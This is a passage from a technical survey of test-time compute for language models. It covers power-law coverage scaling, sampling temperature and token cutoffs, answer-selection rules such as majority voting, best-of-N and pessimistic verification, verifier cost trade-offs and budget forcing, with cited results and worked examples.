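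The argument takes two lines. Suppose that near zero the problems' success probabilities have density C p^(b−1), and replace (1 − p)ᵏ by e^(−kp), which is accurate for small p. Then the average failure rate at large k is

∫ e^(−kp) · C p^(b−1) dp = C Γ(b) k⁻ᵇ

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant once b is fixed. Roughly speaking, the problems still unsolved after k traces are those with p below about 1/k, and the share of such problems shrinks as k⁻ᵇ. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), so nine traces reach 90% and ninety-nine reach 99%. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions. A power law in the average requires a power-law pile-up of problems near p = 0.

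The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark, and adding a few very hard problems to the benchmark would change it. It also changes with training. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already derived a power-law decay from a simple model of memorisation. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analyses a linear model in which some examples are inherently noisier than others. In that model, the exponent grows with the number of training examples until it reaches a limit set by the examples' difficulty. The resulting advice is to train until the exponent levels off and then use further compute for repeated attempts. Linear regression is very different from a language model, though a small experiment with GSM8K problems behaved similarly.

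Coverage at large k is hard to predict by measuring it at small k, plotting it on logarithmic axes and extending a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The points on the line all come from the same traces, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may also begin only at larger k than was measured. Some of the extended lines predicted coverage above 100%.

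Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how p is distributed over the problems. They assume a beta distribution, a two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to 1, fit it to the observed success counts by maximum likelihood, and use it to compute average coverage at any k. They always draw the next trace from the problem with the fewest successes so far, because at large k, coverage is nearly the same for p = 0.25 and p = 0.75. They tested forecasts up to k = 1,000 against 10,000 stored traces per problem, and theirs were the most accurate on MATH, on programming problems and on a set of harmful requests.

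A beta distribution puts no weight on exactly p = 0, so this forecast's coverage always approaches 100% as k grows. If a model has no chance of solving some problems, the forecast will be too high at large k.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, found that the top end of a scorer's ratings resembles the tail of a bell curve, and they use a few traces to predict the highest rating among N traces. For a bell curve, the expected best of 10, 100 and 1,000 draws lies 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. A higher rating improves accuracy only to the extent that the scorer rates correct answers above wrong ones.

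### What temperature does to a trace

All of this assumes that repeated traces differ, and temperature is the usual way to make them differ. At each position the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The program turns the scores into probabilities by

p(j) = exp(z_j / T) / Σᵥ exp(z_v / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This has the same effect as raising each probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to 1.

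Suppose that at some position three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 9.9%, and that another 100,000 tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally.

| Temperature | First token | Second | Third | All 100,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 7.4% | 1.8% | about 0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 20.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 63.4% | 22.3% | 12.4% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 86.2% |

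At T = 0 the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Every trace is then the same, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware, so a thousand traces give no better coverage than one. A low temperature gives some variety among the leading candidates. A higher one gives more, but it also raises the probability of the long tail of tokens that make no sense in context. If every position looked like this one, a trace of 500 tokens would contain about half a tail token on average at T = 1 and about nine at T = 1.2. Real models are nearly certain at most positions, so the damage usually starts at a higher temperature than this.

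*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, draws 16 traces per problem on MATH500. Coverage was 91.80% at temperature 1.0 and 82.40% at 1.8. A schedule that started at 2.0 and cooled during the trace reached only 73.60%, even though its temperature was below 1.8 after roughly the first 110 tokens. Early mistakes seem to do the most harm, which makes sense because every later token builds on them.

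The best temperature differs from problem to problem. Orly and colleagues drew about 1,500 traces per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on MATH500, a programming benchmark and a test of social reasoning. Almost every problem followed one of two patterns. If greedy decoding solved the problem, the success rate only fell as the temperature rose. If greedy decoding failed, the success rate rose to a single peak and then fell. Harder problems had narrower peaks that overlapped less, although the overlap shrank only with the logarithm of hardness.

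### The plateau and the mixture

If accuracy peaks at different temperatures for different problems, spreading traces over several temperatures might work better. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested this in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* on four Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They sampled at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, with one trace per problem at 0 and 1,024 at each of the others. The benchmarks were AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the 134 hardest problems of MATH500, a set of programming problems and Hi-ToM, which tests reasoning about what characters in a story believe. The baseline was coverage with 1,024 traces at temperature 0.6.

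| Model | AIME 2025, T = 0.6 | AIME 2025, mixed | AIME 2024, T = 0.6 | AIME 2024, mixed | MATH500 (hardest), T = 0.6 | MATH500 (hardest), mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 80.0% | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.0% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.7% | 50.0% | 43.3% | 50.0% | 92.5% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.0% | 36.7% | 23.3% | 30.0% | 88.1% | 94.0% |

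The mixture covered 7.3 points more on average across all four models and five benchmarks, and 6.9 points more on the three mathematics sets alone.

Average single-trace accuracy, by contrast, was nearly the same at every temperature. Both results can hold because the average depends mostly on easy problems, which the model solves at any temperature. On a 30-problem contest, a problem that the model solves twice in 1,024 traces adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point to average accuracy but 3.3 points to coverage at 1,024 traces. Researchers who measured only average accuracy had therefore concluded that temperature hardly matters for reasoning.

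Wu and colleagues also report a plateau. With Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 at temperature 0.7, increasing the number of traces per problem from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no additional problems. Under a power law with b = 0.3, this thirteenfold increase would have solved about half of the remaining problems.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The plateau appears only after correct answers with invalid reasoning are excluded. In the raw results, the larger run produced correct final answers to problems that the smaller run had missed. Wu and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5, to compare those traces with human-written solutions, and it judged the reasoning invalid in every case. The 4-billion-parameter model had been guessing, and drawing more traces gave it more chances to guess correctly.

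Random guessing alone can produce high coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, when a test has a limited set of possible answers. AIME has only a thousand, so a random guess is right one time in a thousand. The chance of at least one correct guess is 64% with 1,024 guesses and above 99.999% with 13,312. Models favour numbers that look plausible instead of guessing uniformly, which can make a correct guess on a given problem more or less likely. With four-option multiple choice, eight random guesses already give 90% coverage. *INFUSER* (2026), on a training method for reasoning models, leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its coverage curves for this reason.

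Wrong reasoning can also reach a right answer without any guess. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such cases from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into types. A trace may compute x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for |x|. It may divide by x without checking that x isn't zero. An unsound method may happen to produce the right number, or the correct expression may appear after steps that don't lead to it. The first two are closer to careless solutions than to guesses, so the number of correct traces in a benchmark run depends partly on how strict the judge is.

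Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use a metric called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a trace as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are right. They used an 8-billion-parameter model as the judge and checked it manually. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with reinforcement learning. On ordinary coverage, which checks only the answer, the base model catches up once both draw enough traces, and some researchers took this as a sign that the training adds no new ability. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024.

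This also affects the power laws. Brown and colleagues scored traces by their final answers on GSM8K and MATH, so some of the rise towards 98% at 10,000 traces may come from lucky guesses. Measuring how much would require reading the rare correct traces, which determine whether a problem counts as solved at large k.

Wu and colleagues applied their check to every AIME problem on which at most 32 of 1,024 traces were correct, but not to MATH500. Their filter is weak when only one or two traces out of a thousand are correct, because a single mistaken verdict from GPT-5 then adds or removes a whole problem.

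### Does mixing temperatures help, or do more traces help?

The 7.3-point difference is between a baseline that uses 1,024 traces per problem and a mixture that uses 12,289, about twelve times as many. At 2,000 tokens a trace, the mixture would use about 25 million tokens per problem.

More traces would raise coverage even if temperature had no effect. If each trace had a 0.0005 probability of solving a problem at every temperature, 1,024 traces would have a 40% chance of solving it, and 12,288 traces (1,024 at each of twelve temperatures) would have a 99.8% chance. Chance alone would also make a grid of solved and unsolved problems by temperature look patchy. Wu and colleagues give the example of an AIME problem about the zeros of sin(7π sin(5x)), which Qwen3-4B solved in 2 of 1,024 traces at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. The successful traces reduced the question to sin(5x) = k/7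 for whole numbers k and counted the solutions, while those at 0.9 guessed from approximate intersections. But if the true success rate at 0.9 were also 2 in 1,024, all 1,024 traces would still fail 13.5% of the time. At that rate, we would expect one or two of twelve temperatures to have no successes.

The mixture should be compared with an equal number of traces at one temperature. Wu and colleagues ran this control only for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, with 13,312 traces at temperature 0.7. The mixture beat it by 6.67 points, or two problems out of 30. The mixture's gain over the 0.6 baseline on the same benchmark was 13.3 points, so about half of that gain disappears when it is compared with the control.

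Whether those two problems show a real effect of temperature depends on how many correct traces each had at temperatures other than 0.7. If a problem's success rate were the same at every temperature and only one trace across both experiments solved it, the chance that this trace came from the part of the mixture drawn at other temperatures would be slightly under 50%. Several correct traces at one temperature, against none in 13,312 at 0.7, would be much harder to attribute to chance.

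The plateau has a similar limit, because zero successes in 13,312 draws don't establish that p is zero. They rule out, with 95% confidence, any p above about 0.0002, since a problem with that success rate would have yielded at least one correct trace 95% of the time. The model might still solve the problem once in 5,000 traces, or once in 50,000. The difference between zero and such a small p hardly matters to anyone paying for tokens, but it does matter for the claim that a model cannot solve a problem at all at a given temperature.

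Wu and colleagues also compare Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of the same model with additional reinforcement learning. With long reasoning switched on, the base model at mixed temperatures and the trained model each left three AIME 2025 problems unsolved. However, the base model had 128 traces at each temperature, while the trained model had 128 in total.

They reduce the computation in two ways. Their program stops work on a problem early when at least 80% of the traces at each temperature agree on an answer and all the temperatures agree with one another. It also drops temperatures 0.1 to 0.3, since higher temperatures can produce the same traces. On the mathematics sets, this saved between 25.0% and 54.4% of the computation with no loss of coverage. The 25.0% saving was for the smallest model on AIME, where early stopping saved essentially nothing, because dropping three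 of the twelve temperatures saves 25% by itself. For Qwen3-8B on AIME the saving was 31.6%, which still leaves about eight times the baseline's computation.

In a broader test at equal numbers of traces, Orly and colleagues compared the best possible division of k traces among temperatures with single temperatures and with the even mixture. The best division beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but most of this advantage disappeared when the single temperature could change with k. The even mixture did slightly worse than a well-tuned single temperature, but never much worse, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who can't tune.

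Suppose two problems peak at different temperatures, each with success rate P at its own best temperature and a lower rate C at a compromise between the two. Splitting k traces between the two best temperatures gives each problem k/2 useful draws at rate P, while using the compromise for all of them gives each problem k draws at rate C. For small rates, the split wins only if P is more than twice C. With P = 0.01 and k = 100, the split solves each problem with probability 39.5%, compared with 45.2% for a compromise at C = 0.006 and 33.0% at C = 0.004. The compromise usually wins because temperature peaks are wide enough for it to keep more than half of the peak rate. The choice of temperature mainly affects problems with hardness near k, so it needs to suit only those.

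The evidence for mixing temperatures is therefore weaker than it appears from the 7.3-point difference. A mixture protects against a badly chosen temperature and may do more for a few very hard problems, but tuning one temperature for the intended budget captures most of the gain. These results all measure coverage. A system that must pick one answer will score lower, particularly on problems where only two traces in a thousand are right and, as Wu and colleagues found, the model's own uncertainty doesn't distinguish them from the wrong ones.

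### Cutting unlikely tokens instead

Temperature affects both the choice among sensible continuations and the risk of a senseless one, but it would be better to control the two separately. In the invented example, deleting every token with a probability under 5% would keep all three candidates and remove the other 100,000 tokens. ε-sampling deletes tokens whose probability is below a fixed threshold ε and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

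Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, argue for a high cutoff when the task is reasoning. They had a model predict each next token in worked solutions and recorded how often the token at each rank matched the solution. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at positions where its top probability exceeded 80%, the first-ranked token was right 90.7% of the time and the second 3.9%. Where the model was unsure, correctness was low at every rank. Sampling randomly only at the least certain positions, with greedy decoding everywhere else, added few new answers and did not improve accuracy. The useful variety came from positions where the top token had a probability between 30% and 60%.

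That goes against a common intuition, and against samplers that add randomness where the model is unsure. Li, Su and colleagues assume that an unsure model is likely to go wrong, and their second rule, Greedy-Threshold, takes the most probable token whenever its probability is under 30%. They compared both rules with plain sampling at temperature 1 on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, using 32 traces per problem and averaging over three runs.

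| Contest and method | Single-trace accuracy | Coverage, 4 traces | Coverage, 32 traces | Different answers among 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, plain | 48.7% | 83.4% | 93.3% | 15.1 |
| AIME 2024, ε = 0.05 | 54.9% | 89.3% | 92.6% | 13.7 |
| AIME 2024, Greedy-Threshold | 55.2% | 86.7% | 94.0% | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025, plain | 56.1% | 85.6% | 92.2% | 13.6 |
| AIME 2025, ε = 0.05 | 56.1% | 86.7% | 95.6% | 13.6 |
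| AIME 2025, Greedy-Threshold | 59.9% | 85.6% | 94.4% | 12.0 |

The clearest gain is in single-trace accuracy on AIME 2024, which rises about six points with no extra tokens. By 32 traces, coverage differs by about one problem or less, in either direction. Results were equal or better with fewer distinct answers, as expected if the lost answers were mostly wrong. A lower temperature also makes unlikely tokens rarer, so lowering T might give some of the same gain. Smaller models benefit more from the cutoff. With a vote over 32 traces on GSM8K, ε-sampling raised Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's accuracy from 38.6% to 46.7%.

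In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) similarly attribute the accuracy lost at high temperature to wrong tokens at a limited number of sensitive positions. They train a small classifier to recognise those positions, then decode greedily there and sample at high temperature elsewhere.

Changing how a trace begins can also add variety. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) starts traces from different first reasoning tokens, taken from the model's eight most probable, and compares this with sampling at temperatures 1.3 and 1.6. Changing the first token gave better coverage, most clearly at 8 to 32 traces, though the high temperatures sometimes caught up at 64. It also largely preserved single-trace accuracy, which the high temperatures lowered. *From Noise to Diversity* instead feeds random vectors into the model's input. With 16 traces, this covered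 36.67% of AIME 2024, against 23.33% for the best temperature setting, a gap of four problems. It made little difference on MATH500, where most methods were already above 90%.

Making traces more diverse doesn't necessarily raise coverage, though. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) selects sets of ten traces to be as different from one another as possible. On GSM8K, these sets were more diverse than ordinary sampling could produce, but coverage didn't rise. The best ordinary setting, at temperature 1.2, already covered 92.5% of the problems, so few remained that a different approach could have solved.

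## Choosing one answer from many traces

A problem counts toward coverage if even one trace in a thousand gets it right. A program that must return one answer has to find that trace without the answer key, so coverage is an upper bound on its accuracy. How close it gets depends on its selection rule. Some rules use no extra tokens, so a better rule is one of the easiest ways to raise accuracy per token.

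### Four rules on one pool

Suppose a model has written N traces, and a scorer has given each one a score between 0 and 1. Let n be the number of traces that end in a particular answer. Majority vote takes the largest n, even if that is less than half of the traces, and best-of-N takes the single highest score. A score-weighted vote adds up the scores of all the traces behind each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Pessimistic verification gives each answer the value

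value = (mean score of its traces) − α × ln N / (n + 1)

and returns the answer with the highest value. The subtracted penalty is large for an answer that only one or two traces support, and it grows slowly with the size of the pool. The constant α sets its strength.

Here are eight invented traces for a problem whose correct answer is 204, with α = 0.5.

| Final answer | Scores of its traces | Votes | Highest score | Total score | Mean minus penalty |
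|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 | **4** | 0.40 | 1.30 | 0.325 − 0.208 = 0.117 |
| 204 (correct) | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 | 3 | 0.80 | **2.25** | 0.750 − 0.260 = **0.490** |
| 96 | 0.95 | 1 | **0.95** | 0.95 | 0.950 − 0.520 = 0.430 |

Majority vote returns 210 because four traces contain the same mistake. Best-of-N returns 96 because one bad trace has the best score. The other two rules return 204, which has reasonable support and good scores.

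The two combined rules can also return different answers. If the scorer had given 0.60 to each trace that answered 210, their scores would total 2.40 and the weighted vote would return 210. Pessimistic verification would still return 204, because it averages the scores and repetition only reduces an answer's penalty. At α = 0, pessimistic verification returns the answer with the highest mean score, here 96, and at very large α it becomes a majority vote. In this pool it returns the correct answer for any α between about 0.4 and 4.

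### When voting settles on the right answer, and when it doesn't

Voting works when the wrong traces are spread over enough different answers that the correct one gets the most votes. Suppose 30% of a model's traces reach the correct answer and seven wrong answers get 10% each. A single trace fails 70% of the time, but in a large pool the correct answer gets about three times as many votes as any other. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* bounds how quickly the correct answer takes the lead as the pool grows.

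 In that 2026 paper, γ is the margin, meaning the share of the most common answer minus the share of the runner-up. With m possible answers, the chance that a vote over N traces misses the most common answer is at most

(m − 1) × e^(−Nγ²/2)

Here m = 8 and γ = 0.2, so 247 traces guarantee a 95% chance of returning the correct answer. The bound is loose, since a direct estimate gives over 99% at 100 traces. It is useful mainly for its dependence on γ², which means that halving the margin quadruples the number of traces it requires.

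This argument holds even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose 30% of traces are still correct, but 45% now make the same mistake. Coverage at 32 traces is above 99.99%, but a vote would be right only about 16% of the time with 32 traces and about 2% with 128. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof that, whenever some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the vote's chance of being right tends to zero as more traces are sampled.

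A benchmark mixes both kinds of problem, so its voting curve can rise and then fall. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out the exact curve for problems with only two possible answers. If a trace is right with probability q, going from 2k − 1 votes to 2k + 1 changes the chance of a correct majority by

C(2k − 1, k) × [q(1 − q)]ᵏ × (2q − 1)

where C(2k − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 2k − 1 votes. Two more votes matter only if the earlier ones were split k to k − 1. The last factor is positive when q is above one half and negative when it is below. The middle factor shrinks most slowly for q near one half, so these close problems dominate the later changes.

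Suppose q, the chance that a single trace is correct, is 0.8 for 70% of a benchmark's problems and 0.4 for the rest. One vote gives 68.0% accuracy, five give 75.5%, and nine give the peak, 76.6%. By then voting solves nearly all the easy problems, but more votes keep lowering accuracy on the others. Accuracy is 70.6% at 101 votes and approaches 70% as votes are added. Liu cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5's voting accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions also rose and then fell.

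Voting works better on mathematics problems with open-ended answers, because a correct answer can win with far less than half of the votes. Bay and Yearick (2026) measured this in *When More Sampling Hurts* on stored traces, including the GSM8K traces that Brown and colleagues released.

| Model and benchmark | Traces per problem | One trace | Majority vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
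| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

On MATH500, the 1-billion-parameter model got more than half of its traces right on only 20% of the problems, but the vote was right on 45%. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems where half or fewer of the traces were right, and the correct answer won because the wrong traces were split among many different answers.

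Voting accuracy on MATH500 was nearly flat after about 64 traces, so the last three quarters of the tokens added almost no accuracy. Bay and Yearick call the level it reaches the modal ceiling, which is the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. They warn that extra traces can lower accuracy, but they measured a plateau on these two benchmarks. *Best-of-∞* (2025) similarly reports that voting accuracy for GPT-OSS-20B on four datasets generally rises towards a fixed limit. The 43-point gap between voting and coverage on MATH500 probably overstates what a better rule could recover, since some of the correct answers in the pool may be lucky guesses.

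### Why best-of-N can get worse

A good scorer can select a correct answer that only one trace reached, which voting cannot do. But best-of-N returns the highest-scoring trace, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong trace with a very high score.

Suppose half of a model's traces are correct and score 0.80, 49% are wrong and score 0.40, and 1% are wrong but score 0.99. Best-of-N succeeds if the N traces include at least one correct trace and none that score 0.99, which happens with probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.49ᴺ.

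| Traces | 1 | 6 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N accuracy | 50.0% | 92.8% | 72.5% | 27.6% |

Accuracy peaks at six traces, and with 128 it is well below that of a single trace. A vote over 128 traces would do much better here unless the wrong traces agreed on one answer. The problem can be easy to miss in average measures of scorer quality, because the rare traces account for only about 9% of this scorer's mean squared error.

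Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a theorem. Let p be the chance that one trace is correct, and let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error over the traces the model writes, counting a correct trace as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For this right-or-wrong case, once N is at least 1/p, their bound on the chance of returning a wrong answer becomes, up to a constant factor,

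e^(−pN) + √N × ε

The first term covers pools that contain no correct trace, and it shrinks quickly as N grows. The second comes from the scorer's errors. Best-of-N returns one of N draws, so any particular trace is at most N times as likely to be returned as to appear in a single draw. If the scorer's mean squared error on a single draw is ε², its mean squared error on returned traces is at most Nε², and its root-mean-square error is at most √N × ε.

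With p = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the sum is 0.48 at 5 traces, 0.24 at 15 and 0.50 at 100. Because the constant is unknown, only the shape of the curve is meaningful. The best N is roughly (1/p) × ln(1/ε), which is larger for harder problems and better scorers. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows like √N × ε, so a sharper proof could not remove the second term in general.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, chooses at random among the high-scoring traces. It sets a level λ so that the average excess of scores over λ equals a chosen value β, with scores below λ counted as zero excess. It then accepts each trace with a probability proportional to its excess. In the invented example, β = 0.2 gives λ ≈ 0.41, and the rule returns a correct trace about 97% of the time in any large pool. The traces scored 0.99 remain 1% of the pool as it grows, so their chance of selection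 levels off. Unlike pessimistic verification, this rule doesn't depend on whether traces agree on an answer.

Huang and colleagues tested both rules on pools of up to 8,192 traces, using four scorers and Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single trace.

| Scorer (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, alternative | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, alternative |
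|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

With the weakest scorer, choosing from 8,192 traces gave lower accuracy on GSM8K than using a single trace. With the better scorers, the difference between best-of-N and the alternative is mostly within the margin of error, about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 on MATH. The comparison also favours the alternative, because Huang and colleagues report it at its best β but fix N at a very large value for best-of-N. Tuning N would probably reduce the loss in accuracy.

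Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, reach a similar conclusion from a regression model that can be solved exactly. Error falls steadily with more samples when the judge is close to the truth, but when the judge is far off, error is lowest at a finite number of samples and rises beyond it. They also found a best number of samples in experiments on GSM8K, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct among the generators and other models as judges.

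### Combining votes with a small scorer

Montgomery and colleagues compared all four rules on the same traces. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, generated 128 traces for each AIME problem and 64 for each problem on two other benchmarks, with at most 16,000 tokens per trace. They averaged accuracy over 1,000 random draws of 32 traces from those pools.

| Rule, 32 traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA (science) |
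|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trace, for comparison | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Score-weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

On AIME 2025, pessimistic verification beat best-of-N by 8.3 points using the same traces and scores. The scores are useful, but best-of-N ignores how many traces agree on each answer. Pessimistic verification beat plain voting by only 2.5 points, though it did better than voting on all four benchmarks. Best-of-N matched voting only on GPQA, possibly because its questions are multiple choice, so wrong answers are spread over fewer options.

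The scorer has 1.5 billion parameters. Montgomery and colleagues trained it on mathematics problems, each with one solution from each of ten models, and discarded problems that all ten solved or all ten missed. For each pair of a correct and an incorrect solution with scores r₁ and r₂, the training loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the correct solution scores well above the incorrect one. A version that read the long reasoning as well as the final write-up was less accurate under every rule.

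α was set to 0.5 using separate validation problems. As the pool grew, best-of-N soon stopped improving and then declined. The two combined rules beat voting by 2.2 to 5.6 points from 2 traces to 128. With four traces, they raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 66.8% to 79.7%, 3.7 points higher than a vote over the same four.

This scorer adds only about 2% to the operations for 32 traces, whereas a verifier that writes its own reasoning needs more operations than generation does. Montgomery and colleagues tested one such verifier, Heimdall, which has 32 billion parameters. Generating 32 traces and checking each once with Heimdall takes as many operations as generating about 80 traces without checking them. With a budget of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, enough for about eight traces, the small scorer with a combined rule was 6.1 points more accurate than Heimdall, and at 10¹⁶ it was 2.5 points more accurate.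 Heimdall was more accurate only at much larger budgets.

### When to write solutions and when to check them

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured how much computation written checks need before they beat a plain vote. In their method a model writes S solutions and then V checks of each one, every check ending in a yes-or-no verdict. The program averages the verdicts and returns the solution with the highest average. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total, measured in solutions, is

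cost = S × (1 + λV)

On 128 MATH problems with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, checking each solution 32 times needed a quarter as many solutions as majority voting to reach the same accuracy, but about 16 times the computation. Each check by the trained verifier takes twice the computation of generating a solution (λ = 2), so a solution with its 32 checks takes 65 times the computation of a solution alone. Across budgets, checking needed 8 times the computation to match voting, presumably with fewer checks per solution.

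| Model and benchmark | Computation to match voting | Computation for a gain | Gain over the best vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | nearly double |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The AIME 2024 row is the strongest evidence for checking answers with a verifier. Llama-3.1-8B rarely solves these problems, but a verifier can pick out a correct answer that is too rare to win a vote. The same pattern appeared within MATH, where the relative gain reached 30% on the hardest problems. The 2.5% gain for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, is less than one problem out of 30.

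For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy from voting levelled off at about 128 solutions, so any further computation has to go into something else, such as checking the solutions. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grew as the computation budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution as the budget to the power 0.39. With ten times the computation, the best allocation should therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

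Two features of the set-up probably make checking look worse than it has to be. λ was based on the maximum lengths allowed for a check and a solution (2,048 and 1,024 tokens for the trained verifier), so checks that end early use less computation than the formula counts. The selection rule also ignores votes, which helped a lot in Montgomery and colleagues' experiment. Verifier quality matters too, since a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to check solutions needed up to 16 times less computation than the same model with only a prompt.

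### Making fewer scorer calls

Checking every solution equally wastes compute, because a few checks are often enough to rule a solution out. The waste is greater when a verifier writes a critique of each step. With 32 traces of ten steps each, that means 320 critiques, which together can easily be longer than the traces.

*GICA* (Amiri and colleagues) treats choosing among traces as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must work out which of several slot machines pays best without playing them all equally often. A bandit algorithm keeps an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for each option, and next tests the one where the result is most likely to change the ranking. GICA looks for the best K traces, and uses the critique of one step to refine its estimates for related steps. On three mathematics benchmarks, with two generators and two verifiers, it matched the accuracy of critiquing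 every step. Compared with competing bandit methods, rather than with critiquing every step, it used 4.6 times fewer verifier calls and 4.5 times less running time.

Comparing solutions in pairs also uses many tokens. *CAPS* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes pairwise checking as the strongest way to select from a pool, but each judgement requires reading two complete solutions. Comparing all pairs among 32 traces would take 496 judgements, and CAPS is a method for choosing which comparisons to make.

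Reducing verifier calls matters mainly when the verifier reads or writes many tokens. Removing every call to Montgomery and colleagues' small scorer, for example, would save only 2% of the computation. A program can also call the verifier on unfinished solutions and abandon those that score low, which saves the tokens needed to finish them. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) ranks candidate next steps before calling the verifier and makes more calls where the ranking is uncertain. On MATH it reports higher accuracy than best-of-N, majority voting and beam search, with 44% fewer verifier calls.

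## One longer chain of thought or several shorter ones

Voting and best-of-N put extra tokens into more traces. A program can instead put them into one longer trace.

### How to lengthen a trace

Most reasoning models now have an effort setting that makes their traces shorter or longer. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts five or six levels for each of the three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Developers give the levels similar names but implement them differently, as Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the prompt. For Qwen3's thinking budget, a program cuts the reasoning off at a limit. Kimi K3's training penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget for the problem. None of these methods guarantees that a higher level solves every problem that a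 lower level solves.

Budget forcing lets a program change the length of a model's chain of thought without special training. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced it in 2025 with a model called s1. A reasoning model ends its thinking by writing a special marker, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes two ways the program can control that marker. To shorten the chain, the program inserts the marker early, so the model must give its current best answer. To lengthen it, the program blocks the marker whenever the model produces it and adds the word "Wait", which usually prompts the model to review its work so far. Accuracy rose with the forced length, and the trend held to some extent even when the program blocked the marker two, four or six times.

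"Wait" works because reinforcement learning has already made the model tend to check its work. Raschka notes that R1 developed this tendency even though DeepSeek based its rewards only on the final answer and its format.

### Search inside a trace

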